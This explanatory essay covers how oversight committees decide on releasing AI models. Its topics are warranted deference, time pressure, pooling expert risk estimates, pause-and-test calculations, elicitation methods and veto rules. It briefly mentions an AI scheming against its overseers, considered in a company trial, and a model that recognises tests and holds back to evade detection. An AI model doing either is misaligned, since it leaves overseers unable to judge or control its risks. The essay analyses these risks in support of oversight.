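Barrett and colleagues allow deciders to rely on a specialist's work if they say they are doing so, show that they know what part the work plays in the argument, and give reasons for trusting it. The paper calls this "warranted deference". Deciders also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. A director who doesn't know how a model works internally can still decide responsibly if only its test results matter. If the decision depends on how the model works, the director has to learn this, justify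 relying on someone who understands it, or refuse to decide.

A team of four, with a leader and the approach's original developer, tried the method for 12 weeks on the imaginary robot maker. The company, whose robots would work beside people, wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team considered ordinary mistakes as well as scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people it serves. It could not make a convincing case for the first plan, to use the agent throughout the company, so it limited the agent to product development and added controls. It also changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for controls and evidence.

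While preparing their personal statements, members of the team also found gaps in what they knew, even though they had built the argument themselves. One admitted knowing what the oversight controls were for but not whether they performed as claimed, even though the decision depended on that. The same person distrusted how complete the case seemed, because a good argument can give "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

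The trial suggests that the method can help improve a plan, but it provides little evidence about whether the tests work, because nobody took them. Each team member prepared a statement on only one of the four subjects, whereas a real decider would need all four. The controls existed only on paper, so the team had no evidence about how well they performed. The people who judged the method had also helped to develop it. Barrett and colleagues separately sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to check whether it could handle great uncertainty, but this involved no actual decision. They describe no trial by a company board or ministry.

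They also leave open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each may have good reasons to trust the next person and still pass on a claim that nobody has checked. In one of the sample tests, deciders must say what they would do if they had accepted a risk on the technical team's word and then learned that the team had not properly understood it either.

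Twelve weeks is too long for a committee that meets on Friday about a launch on Monday, but the register would fit on a page. In the invented example, the chair would have to write that she is relying on the biology filter and knows what it is for, but does not know whether it works. She would then need to ask the head of operations for a reason to trust it.

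## Does time pressure make group decisions worse?

A committee that faces a launch date may skip steps that take time, such as collecting facts from every member, hearing a critic and testing whether a decider understands the evidence. Groups in a hurry tend to decide worse. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a 2012 review, concludes that pressure generally increases speed at the expense of quality, because people explore less and fall back on familiar routines. The review also distinguishes the quality of a group's work from the group's productivity. A committee that approves four routine updates in a morning, a little less carefully than it could have, may have used its time well, but saving time wouldn't justify taking less care over a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

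Researchers use "time pressure" to mean different things: a shorter time limit, a prize for speed, a penalty for lateness, or the alarm people feel in a crisis. This explains some of the conflicts in their results.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed the best-known explanation of how time pressure affects groups, the Attentional Focus Model. Under pressure, a group concentrates on whatever seems most central to finishing the task and ignores the rest. A little pressure helps because members stop chatting and get to work, but with more pressure they start to overlook things that matter. In their 1992 experiment, which gave groups different amounts of time for a task, performance first rose and then fell as time grew shorter, and members spent less effort on social talk. In *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004), Karau and Kelly still described the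 research on time pressure in groups as small, though growing.

If the model is right, hurrying should do harm when the facts that stand out are misleading. Karau and Kelly tested this in 1999 with groups of three who chose between two invented cholesterol drugs. The full set of facts favoured the second drug, but in some groups each member's own facts favoured the first (a hidden profile). Bowman (2002) summarises the results in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*. Hurried groups chose better than unhurried ones when every member had all the facts, but worse when members began with a mild preference for the wrong drug. When members began with a strong preference for the wrong drug, hurried groups did slightly better, contrary to the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

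Bowman doubted that last result. The hurried groups had to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful, and all the groups said they felt little pressure. He therefore ran a stronger version of the experiment with 118 groups of three students. Before the discussion, 87% of members favoured the wrong drug.

These groups had no time limit. Half could enter a draw for a $60 prize if they chose the right drug. The other half, who had a stopwatch on hand, also had to be among the fastest correct groups to enter. These hurried groups finished in under four minutes on average, while the others took almost twelve. The hurried groups chose the right drug less often and reported spending more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew.

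*Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (Bowman and Wittenbaum, 2012) compared groups that kept their fact sheets during discussion with groups that had to argue from memory. Among the groups working from memory, those with more time did no better than those in a hurry. Extra time made more difference to groups with sheets. These groups favoured facts known to only one member, and did so more strongly when they weren't in a hurry. Groups did best when each member's sheet also marked the facts that only that member had. A safety committee that postpones its meeting by a day but still discusses the test results from memory may gain very little.

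A Purdue University dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, used a similar task and found that time pressure made decisions worse only when members began in strong agreement on the wrong drug. This fits Bowman's result but contradicts the 1999 experiment, in which pressure made decisions worse when members mildly preferred the wrong option. The idea that moderate pressure is best is also uncertain. In *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups*, groups solved a logic problem under three levels of time pressure. The quality of their work differed at each level but didn't follow the predicted curve.

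Time pressure sometimes makes no difference. Among the studies Bowman reviews, mock juries with different time limits followed much the same process, and product development teams under pressure made products as good as those of other teams. Groups that met sitting down talked for longer than groups that met standing up, but their decisions were no better. In other studies, hurried members deferred more to the leader, shared speaking time less equally and disregarded their usual procedures. This is worrying for a committee of specialists, because the biologist may be the only member who can correct the chair about biology.

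Unexpected changes to a deadline may matter too. *Task context changes* reports two experiments in which teams became less creative after an unexpected change in their time or workload. Reviewers face this kind of disruption when a company brings a launch forward because of a rival's announcement. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion* (Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2015), a study of 111 project teams, found that the effect of perceived time pressure depended on whether someone led the team in managing its time.

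Time pressure may harm mixed groups more than uniform ones. Kearney, Razinskas and colleagues (2022), in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*, studied 142 teams of four and found that pressure hurt the performance of gender-diverse teams more. A plausible guess is that the same is true of teams that mix professions, since people from different fields need more time to explain themselves to one another.

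These experiments can show that hurrying caused a worse choice, because the researchers decided which groups hurried. But discussing an invented drug for four minutes is very different from making a decision that a company's revenue depends on. Studies of regulators are more useful for understanding that kind of decision.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992. Congress then let it charge drug makers fees, and in return the agency agreed to review nine out of ten applications by a target date. Reviewers had six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but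 missing them put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk.

Drug approvals soon bunched up just before the deadlines. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) calculated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month. For drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. When Congress cut the deadline for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, a shift that the difficulty of the science can't explain.

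It is harder to tell whether the rushed approvals were worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn that compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with all others. They counted how many later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They originally reported figures of 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the rest.

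The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The threefold difference is large but is based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 12% and 6%.

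The later analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the maker's experience and how new the drug was. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues' standard errors suggest that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

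In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and using different controls, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, was defending his agency's record, just as Carpenter was defending his own research. The bunching of approvals is well established, but the evidence linking it to later safety problems is only suggestive.

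Such a link is plausible because reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, at the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried that reviewers were rushing the labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. Something similar could happen at an AI company if testers spent most of the available weeks measuring what a model can do, leaving only the last few days to check the safeguards and decide who gets access.

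Deadlines also have benefits. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, and sick people got useful drugs sooner. The analysis includes only drugs that the FDA approved, so it can detect missed hazards but can't show whether hurried reviewers also rejected more good drugs (false stops).

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) studied examiners at the US patent office, who have about 19 hours on average to decide whether an invention deserves a patent. When the office promotes examiners, it gives them less time for the same kind of application. Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners and found that, after promotion, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

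With less time, patent examiners mainly granted more patents, rather than making more errors in both directions. This is because an American applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds grounds for refusing it, so a refusal requires a search for earlier inventions and a written argument. An examiner who runs out of time to make that argument grants the patent.

Both studies resemble an AI safety team's reviews more closely than the laboratory tasks do. Professionals judged real products under rules that affected their own work, and the applicants wanted quick approval. The examiners had hours and the drug reviewers had months, rather than minutes, and their mistakes might not come to light for years.

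But nobody assigned the deadlines at random. Some drugs may reach the last two months of a review because they are difficult cases, and those drugs may cause more problems later whoever reviews them. Widely used drugs also attract more reports of side effects, and so more warnings. Promotion gives patent examiners more independence as well as less time. Promoted examiners also have more experience, but experience builds gradually, while the hours drop on a particular date. Patent examiners mostly work alone, so the study provides little evidence about committees.

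### Governments in a crisis

A crisis combines a shortage of time with fear. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on people, groups and organisations under threat and proposed a theory they called threat rigidity. It holds that threatened groups take in less information, leave more decisions to the people at the top and fall back on what they already know how to do. This works well against a familiar danger, such as a fire in a building where everyone has practised leaving, but badly against a new one. Threat rigidity may explain why the Trump administration used export controls, an old tool, against the new problem of Fable 5, but the lack of other binding powers explains it just as well.

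Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is better known. Janis, a Yale psychologist, studied disasters such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He concluded that members of a close-knit, isolated group with a forceful leader may care more about staying united than about deciding well, especially under stress. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and don't plan for failure. Bowman notes that later versions of the theory make time pressure one of the main causes.

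The evidence for groupthink is mixed. Janis picked cases whose outcomes he already knew, and experiments have often failed to show that close-knit groups decide worse. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested the theory against historical accounts of how such groups had worked, and found that faulty organisation and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but closeness and external threats did not reliably predict them. If that is right, an oversight body should worry less about the urgency of a crisis than about a leader who announces his view first or a meeting with no agreed way of examining alternatives.

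Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) tested whether careful decisions turn out better. They scored the US government's handling of 19 international crises after the Second World War for seven defects, such as ignoring alternatives, neglecting the risks of the favoured option and making no contingency plans. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for international tension. Crises handled with more defects had worse outcomes on both measures, with correlations of about 0.6.

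In 1989, David Welch challenged the study by using newly available evidence to re-examine one of its examples of good decision-making, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He concluded that President Kennedy's advisers had made more of these mistakes than the study recorded. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that Welch's reassessment contained major errors. One wrong score would still leave 18 other crises, but if the best-documented case is this hard to score, the others may be unreliable too. The scores for process also came from histories written after the outcome was known, and historians look harder for mistakes when a policy has failed.

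Even if the correlation is sound, it concerns how carefully the governments decided, not how long they had. Nearly all of the crises were urgent, so the study can't show how the same governments would have decided with another month. It does suggest that some groups avoid most of these defects even in an emergency.

President Kennedy thought the extra days had mattered. He learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, kept the discovery secret, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. At first he and many of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. In a television interview that December, he said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within the first 24 hours. The advisers' change of mind over that week supports his view, although he had reason to praise a process that ended well.

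### Executives who decided quickly

The main evidence that groups can decide both quickly and carefully comes from business. Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management researcher at Stanford, studied how top executives at eight makers of small computers made major decisions, such as whether to launch a new product or form an alliance. In her 1989 article, the fast teams took less than four months, while the slow ones took more than six months and sometimes over a year.

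The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. They could do this quickly because they constantly followed their business through frequent meetings and up-to-date figures on sales, stock and cash, so they already knew most of what they needed when a decision came up. They also compared several options at once, which quickly showed the weaknesses of each and left them with a fallback. Slow teams tended to examine one option at a time and start again when it failed.

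The fast teams handled disagreement by what Eisenhardt called "consensus with qualification". The executives discussed the question and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the executive responsible for that area decided, taking into account what the others had said, so nobody could hold up the decision by refusing to agree. Some slow teams kept looking for full agreement until an outside event forced them to decide.

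An AI company could copy the procedure, but it would first have to decide which executive is responsible for releases. If a release counts as a product decision, the chief executive and the head of product decide, and both want the launch. If it counts as a safety decision, the head of safety replaces the head of product. The executives at Eisenhardt's firms may have disagreed about strategy, but their procedure didn't have to protect the public from decisions that benefited the company.

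Eisenhardt's study was also small, covering eight firms in one industry, and relied largely on executives' accounts of past decisions. People at a thriving company may remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. The fast firms performed better, but success may have made quick decisions easier, for example by giving them money to correct mistakes. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) studied 32 organisations in three industries and confirmed that those which considered more alternatives at once decided faster. But faster decisions went with better performance only in biotechnology, the most rapidly changing of the three.

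A "fast" decision in Eisenhardt's study took a few months. The American government's access period for frontier models is at most 30 days, and the order against Fable 5 took about one day. The executives she studied show that a group can save time by preparing well, but she did not study any team that had to decide within a day.

### When is a short deadline harmful?

Some deadlines are too short however well a group prepares. If a test takes two days, a committee with one day must decide without the result. Kennedy's advisers needed most of a week to move away from their first idea. Past that minimum, extra time helps only if people use it to learn something. If nobody in government thought of trying Amazon's technique on another model on 12 June, officials might only have made more phone calls even if they'd had a whole week.

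A deadline that can be met only by approving something is probably more dangerous than one that is merely short. FDA reviewers could meet their deadlines by rejecting a drug, but a company's safety committee can't meet a launch date by rejecting the launch. The American access period also favors release, because once it ends the developer may release the model even if the government's testers haven't finished.

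The patent study suggests that changing which decision needs reasons can change which error a hurried group makes. Examiners granted more patents when they had less time because they had to give reasons only for refusals. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule requires reasons for going without stronger precautions, so a company that runs out of time has to add those precautions. Hurrying then leads to more unnecessary precautions and fewer missed hazards.

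The evidence for preparation is more varied, but most of it is indirect. Eisenhardt's fast teams were well informed before the question arose, and in Tetlock's analysis poor procedures predicted trouble but threat did not. Neither study can prove that preparation caused the better decisions, because well-run organisations may do most things better. Bowman's experiment can show cause and effect, but only for a very modest kind of preparation, a sheet telling members which facts only they had.

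A committee about to meet can check for bias in its deadline more easily than for any of these other problems. The chair can ask what will happen if the members haven't decided when time runs out. If the model will go on sale anyway, the members should find out at the start of the meeting which tests won't be finished by the deadline.

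## How can conflicting estimates lead to one decision?

A committee may run out of time to gather evidence while its experts' estimates still conflict. Suppose a company has released a model, and five experts estimate the chance that it will enable serious harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The committee must decide today whether to withdraw the model.

The oversight body must also decide for itself how bad each mistake would be, since this is a value judgement. Suppose the harm would be a loss of 100 units, and withdrawing the model would lose 10 units in revenue and benefit to users. If the chance of harm is p, leaving the model on sale has an expected loss of 100p. Withdrawing it loses 10 units either way, assuming this prevents the harm, so withdrawal is worth it when p is above 10%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, state the general rule that a body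 should act when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting prevents.

Three of the experts give estimates below 10% and two give estimates above it. The committee can combine these estimates into one (pooling) with any of several formulas, and the formula it chooses determines its decision.

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.6% | Withdraw |
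| Median (the middle estimate) | 5% | Leave on sale |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | Leave on sale |

The third formula uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Multiplying all five odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.071, or a probability of 6.6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as an ordinary average of the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for nearly three quarters as much as going from 20% to 40%, compared with a twentieth as much in the mean of the probabilities.

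Gaps of this size occur in practice. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean answer was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### When each formula is defensible

Tammet and colleagues simulated situations in which they knew the correct probability. They found that the right formula for combining estimates depends on what the estimates represent and how their sources are related.

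The mean is correct when the estimates describe different possible situations and nobody knows which one is real. For example, the three experts with lower estimates might assume that a filter works, while the other two each assume a different way for criminals to get past it. If the committee finds all five accounts equally plausible, its probability should be 13.6%. If it finds some more plausible, it should give them more weight.

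The mean estimate can be badly wrong when each expert has separate evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Each would presumably go higher on hearing what the other knows, so the combined estimate should be above 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct method is to multiply the analysts' new odds together and divide by their starting odds, which gives a probability of 84%.

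The same method gives very different answers for the five AI experts, depending on the probability they started from. If they all began at 2% and then saw independent evidence, the combined probability is 91%. If they began at 5%, it is 19%, and if they began at 10%, it is about 1%. The committee therefore can't combine such estimates responsibly without asking what each expert has seen. It is simpler to have the experts share their evidence and then estimate again.

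Once everyone has the same evidence, multiplying would count it five times. The geometric mean of odds avoids this. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that it also gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a test gives a result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous. The geometric mean of odds rises to 17.6% in either order, while the arithmetic mean rises to 26% if each expert updates first and 32% if the committee pools first. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert said 0.001% instead of 1%, the pooled estimate would fall from 6.6% to under 2%.

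The median is harder to manipulate than the mean. If the most worried expert said 90% instead of 40%, the mean would rise to 23.6% while the median stayed at 5%. But the median would also stay at 5% if that expert had raised the estimate after finding something the others had missed. The median suits a large survey better than a panel of five specialists.

In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, with independent evidence and a threshold of 20%, averaging raised the avoidable cost by about 10%, from 0.165 to 0.182. This increase is modest over many decisions, but in a single case like the example, the choice of formula can reverse the decision. A committee should therefore choose its formula before it sees the estimates, so that nobody can pick one that gives the answer they want.

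### Pausing to run a test

The committee may have a better option than leaving the model on sale or withdrawing it. Suppose it can switch the model off for a few days and run a test that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. The pause causes a loss of 1 whatever the result, and withdrawal adds a loss of 10 only if the test confirms the danger. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 1 + 10p.

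| Expert's estimate | Leave on sale | Withdraw | Pause and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 5 |

Pausing has a lower expected loss than leaving the model on sale when 1 + 10p is less than 100p, which means when p is above 1/90, or about 1.1%. It has a lower expected loss than withdrawal when p is below 90%. Four of the five experts should therefore support the pause, and by the fifth expert's estimate, pausing adds only 0.1 to the expected loss. The committee no longer has to choose a pooling formula, because all three pooled estimates lead to the same action.

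The test is most valuable to someone whose estimate is exactly at the 10% threshold. That person should accept a loss of up to 9 units from a pause, whereas the expert whose estimate is 1% should accept no more than 0.9.

The result depends on two assumptions, that the test is perfect and that no harm happens during the pause. The second assumption matters less here. If a tenth of the harm happened before the test result came in, pausing would still be the best option for estimates between 1.25% and 45%, and the same four experts would support it.

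The conclusions change much more if the test is imperfect. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the committee follows the result, the expected cost of pausing to test becomes 2 + 27p, and pausing is best only when p is between about 2.7% and 30%. Now only the experts whose estimates are 5% and 20% should support a pause. The expert whose estimate is 40% would still put the danger at 13% after a clean result, and so would want to withdraw the model whatever the test showed. Pausing is still best at all three pooled estimates.

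If the model can recognise a test and hold back, so that the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, the range shrinks to between 7.1% and 11.1%. None of the five experts would then support pausing for the test. Before agreeing to a pause, a committee should ask how often the proposed test would miss a dangerous model.

### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director for intelligence put it at 60%. Most advisers seemed to be at about 80%, and some were at 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly treated the odds as about even. In a television interview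 a week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" (quoted in WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser average four of the figures, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and get 69%. The median is 70% and the geometric mean of odds gives 75%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the lowest figure deserved less weight because it came from a group told to be sceptical. Obama's number was well below all three results.

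Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that people often retreat to 50% when a question is complicated, and often shade a probability towards caution. They think caution belongs in the judgement of how bad each outcome would be. An AI expert who believes the risk is 10% but says 40% to be safe makes the same mistake, though by raising the estimate rather than lowering it. The committee has already allowed for the severity of the harm in its threshold, so using the 40% estimate would count that severity twice.

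They also recommend that analysts give a single probability and, separately, say how much it might change if the decision waited. In one of their invented scenarios, the chance that bin Laden is present is 70% now and will probably be 60%, 70% or 80% after another month. In another, it is also 70% now, but there is a 35% chance that new intelligence will confirm his presence and a 15% chance that it will rule it out. Waiting is worth much more in the second scenario. A leader given a range such as "40 to 95%" can't tell which scenario applies.

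### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The pooled number can only be as good as the estimates, which organisers can obtain through established procedures known as expert elicitation. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer separately, an organiser circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior.

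The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts before the organisers combine their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works for AI. Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The organisers then lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. Afterwards each expert estimates again in private, and the organisers combine these second estimates. The experts don't have to agree or even change their minds. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking in this order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

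Unlike either of these procedures, Roger Cooke's Classical Model measures how well each expert estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) explain that it scores experts on calibration questions, which come from their own field and have true answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts score well for statistical accuracy if, for example, ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time do so, and for informativeness if their ranges are narrow. The organisers then use these scores to weight each expert's answers to the real question, and an expert who scores poorly can get no weight. In the example, leaving out the expert at 40% would lower the mean from 13.6% to 7%, which could reverse the decision.

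Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to be wary of experts whose accuracy hasn't been tested. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those applications. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which biases the result in favor of performance weighting.

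Cross-validation is a fairer check, in which researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents such results for 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is beneficial. The advantage tends to shrink on the questions that weren't used to set the weights. Much of this evidence also comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and cross-validation can't show whether experts who do well on calibration questions also do well on the question the committee cares about.

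### What experts have estimated about AI

The most detailed expert elicitation on AI and hacking is reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. Using the IDEA protocol, they estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They judged each step of an attack separately, for AI systems able to solve progressively harder hacking problems.

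The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. They also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated a value with AI at a third of the value without it. A committee that took only a final number from each expert would not have noticed this.

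Murray and colleagues then modelled nine kinds of attack, mostly using estimates from language models in place of human experts. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and think the main benefit is showing experts exactly where they disagree.

For biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. A committee using these figures should base its calculation on the increase of 1.2 percentage points, because withdrawing a model leaves the other 0.3% in place. Even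 that increase overstates what one company can prevent if other companies' models have the same abilities. But an epidemic of this size could easily do 1,000 times as much harm as a withdrawal, which would put the threshold for withdrawal at 0.1%.

A later project compared forecasts with a real result. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The virologists were furthest off, with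 a median forecast of 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16%, though the samples were too small for a firm ranking.

The same people had also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, the range was much narrower, and the median among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have learned from the trial or simply moved towards the group, and the survey doesn't show which.

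*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method to collect 272 experts' estimates of how severe various AI harms would be over five years. Such a study can help a government set priorities, but a committee can't use it to determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Can a committee do this in a day?

Murray and colleagues' procedure took "weeks or months" because each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, in each of two rounds. A committee with one question and five experts who already know the evidence needs far fewer estimates. It could collect written estimates in half an hour, discuss the largest differences for an hour and ask for second estimates the same afternoon. This would keep the parts that matter most, private first estimates and a discussion of reasons, but how much quality it would lose is unknown. *Toward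 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also notes that combining discussion with a mathematical formula improves results, and that simple models do better than needlessly complex ones.

Cooke's method is feasible in a day only if the experts have already answered the calibration questions, which someone has to write first. In cybersecurity, the question writers can draw on decades of records on vulnerabilities and breaches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no comparable database exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that haven't happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that experts necessarily lack a track record in forecasting the arrival of human-level AI.

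The Active Site trial shows one way to create such questions. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had answered. The 15 most accurate had put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, so weighting by accuracy would have changed little. Scoring people on old models can also mislead. Someone who always thinks AI is useless would have done well on a trial from mid-2025, but might be the wrong person to trust about a much stronger model. AI companies could produce fresher questions with little extra work by asking their advisers to predict the results of each round of safety tests before seeing them.

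Language models that simulate experts can give estimates in minutes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants found this promising because some simulated panels had closely matched human ones. In Murray and colleagues' study, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in attacks and damage. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI, where an oversight body would rely on the method most.

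### The objection from false precision

A figure like 6.6% looks like a measurement, but it comes from five people's guesses. Obama made a similar complaint when he said his advisers had offered him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The economist John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* cites that remark against Friedman and Zeckhauser, and disputes that Obama had concluded the odds were about 50/50. Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If "50/50" was only his way of saying he didn't know, there is little point in comparing it with 69%.

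Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that vague language only hides the number. An official who calls a risk "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, an account of a talk by Friedman, adds that rounding probabilities loses a statistically significant amount of precision, and that estimates tend to cluster in the middle when people use words. This would be a serious problem for the committee in the example, whose decision depends on whether a small risk is nearer 1% or 10%. If the committee leaves the model on sale without naming a probability, it still acts as though the risk were below 10%.

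The reply is convincing, but it doesn't make the five experts' guesses any more accurate. The committee can, however, check how wrong the pooled figure would have to be to change the decision. If the only options are withdrawing the model and leaving it on sale, a true risk of 10% instead of the pooled 6.6% would be enough. If the committee can also pause for a decisive test, pausing would still be the best choice even if the figure were wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

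## Should one objection be enough to stop a system?

If a committee combines experts' estimates into one number, it can miss a danger that only one of them has noticed. It can instead ask each reviewer for a yes or a no and agree beforehand how many objections will stop the system. Before a rocket launch, for example, the flight director polls each flight controller in turn, and a single "no-go" puts the launch on hold.

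Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each objects to a dangerous system with a probability of 0.8 and to a safe one with a probability of 0.1. If one objection is enough to stop a system, a dangerous one gets through only when all five reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A safe system goes ahead only if all five approve it, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. This single-veto rule therefore stops 99.97% of dangerous systems, but also 41% of safe ones.

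Under majority rule, at least three of the five reviewers must object to stop a system. There are ten ways to pick three objectors, so the chance of exactly three objections to a dangerous system is 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2, or 20.5%. The chances of four and five objections are 41.0% and 32.8%, so the total chance of stopping the system is 94%. The same calculation for a safe system gives 0.9%.

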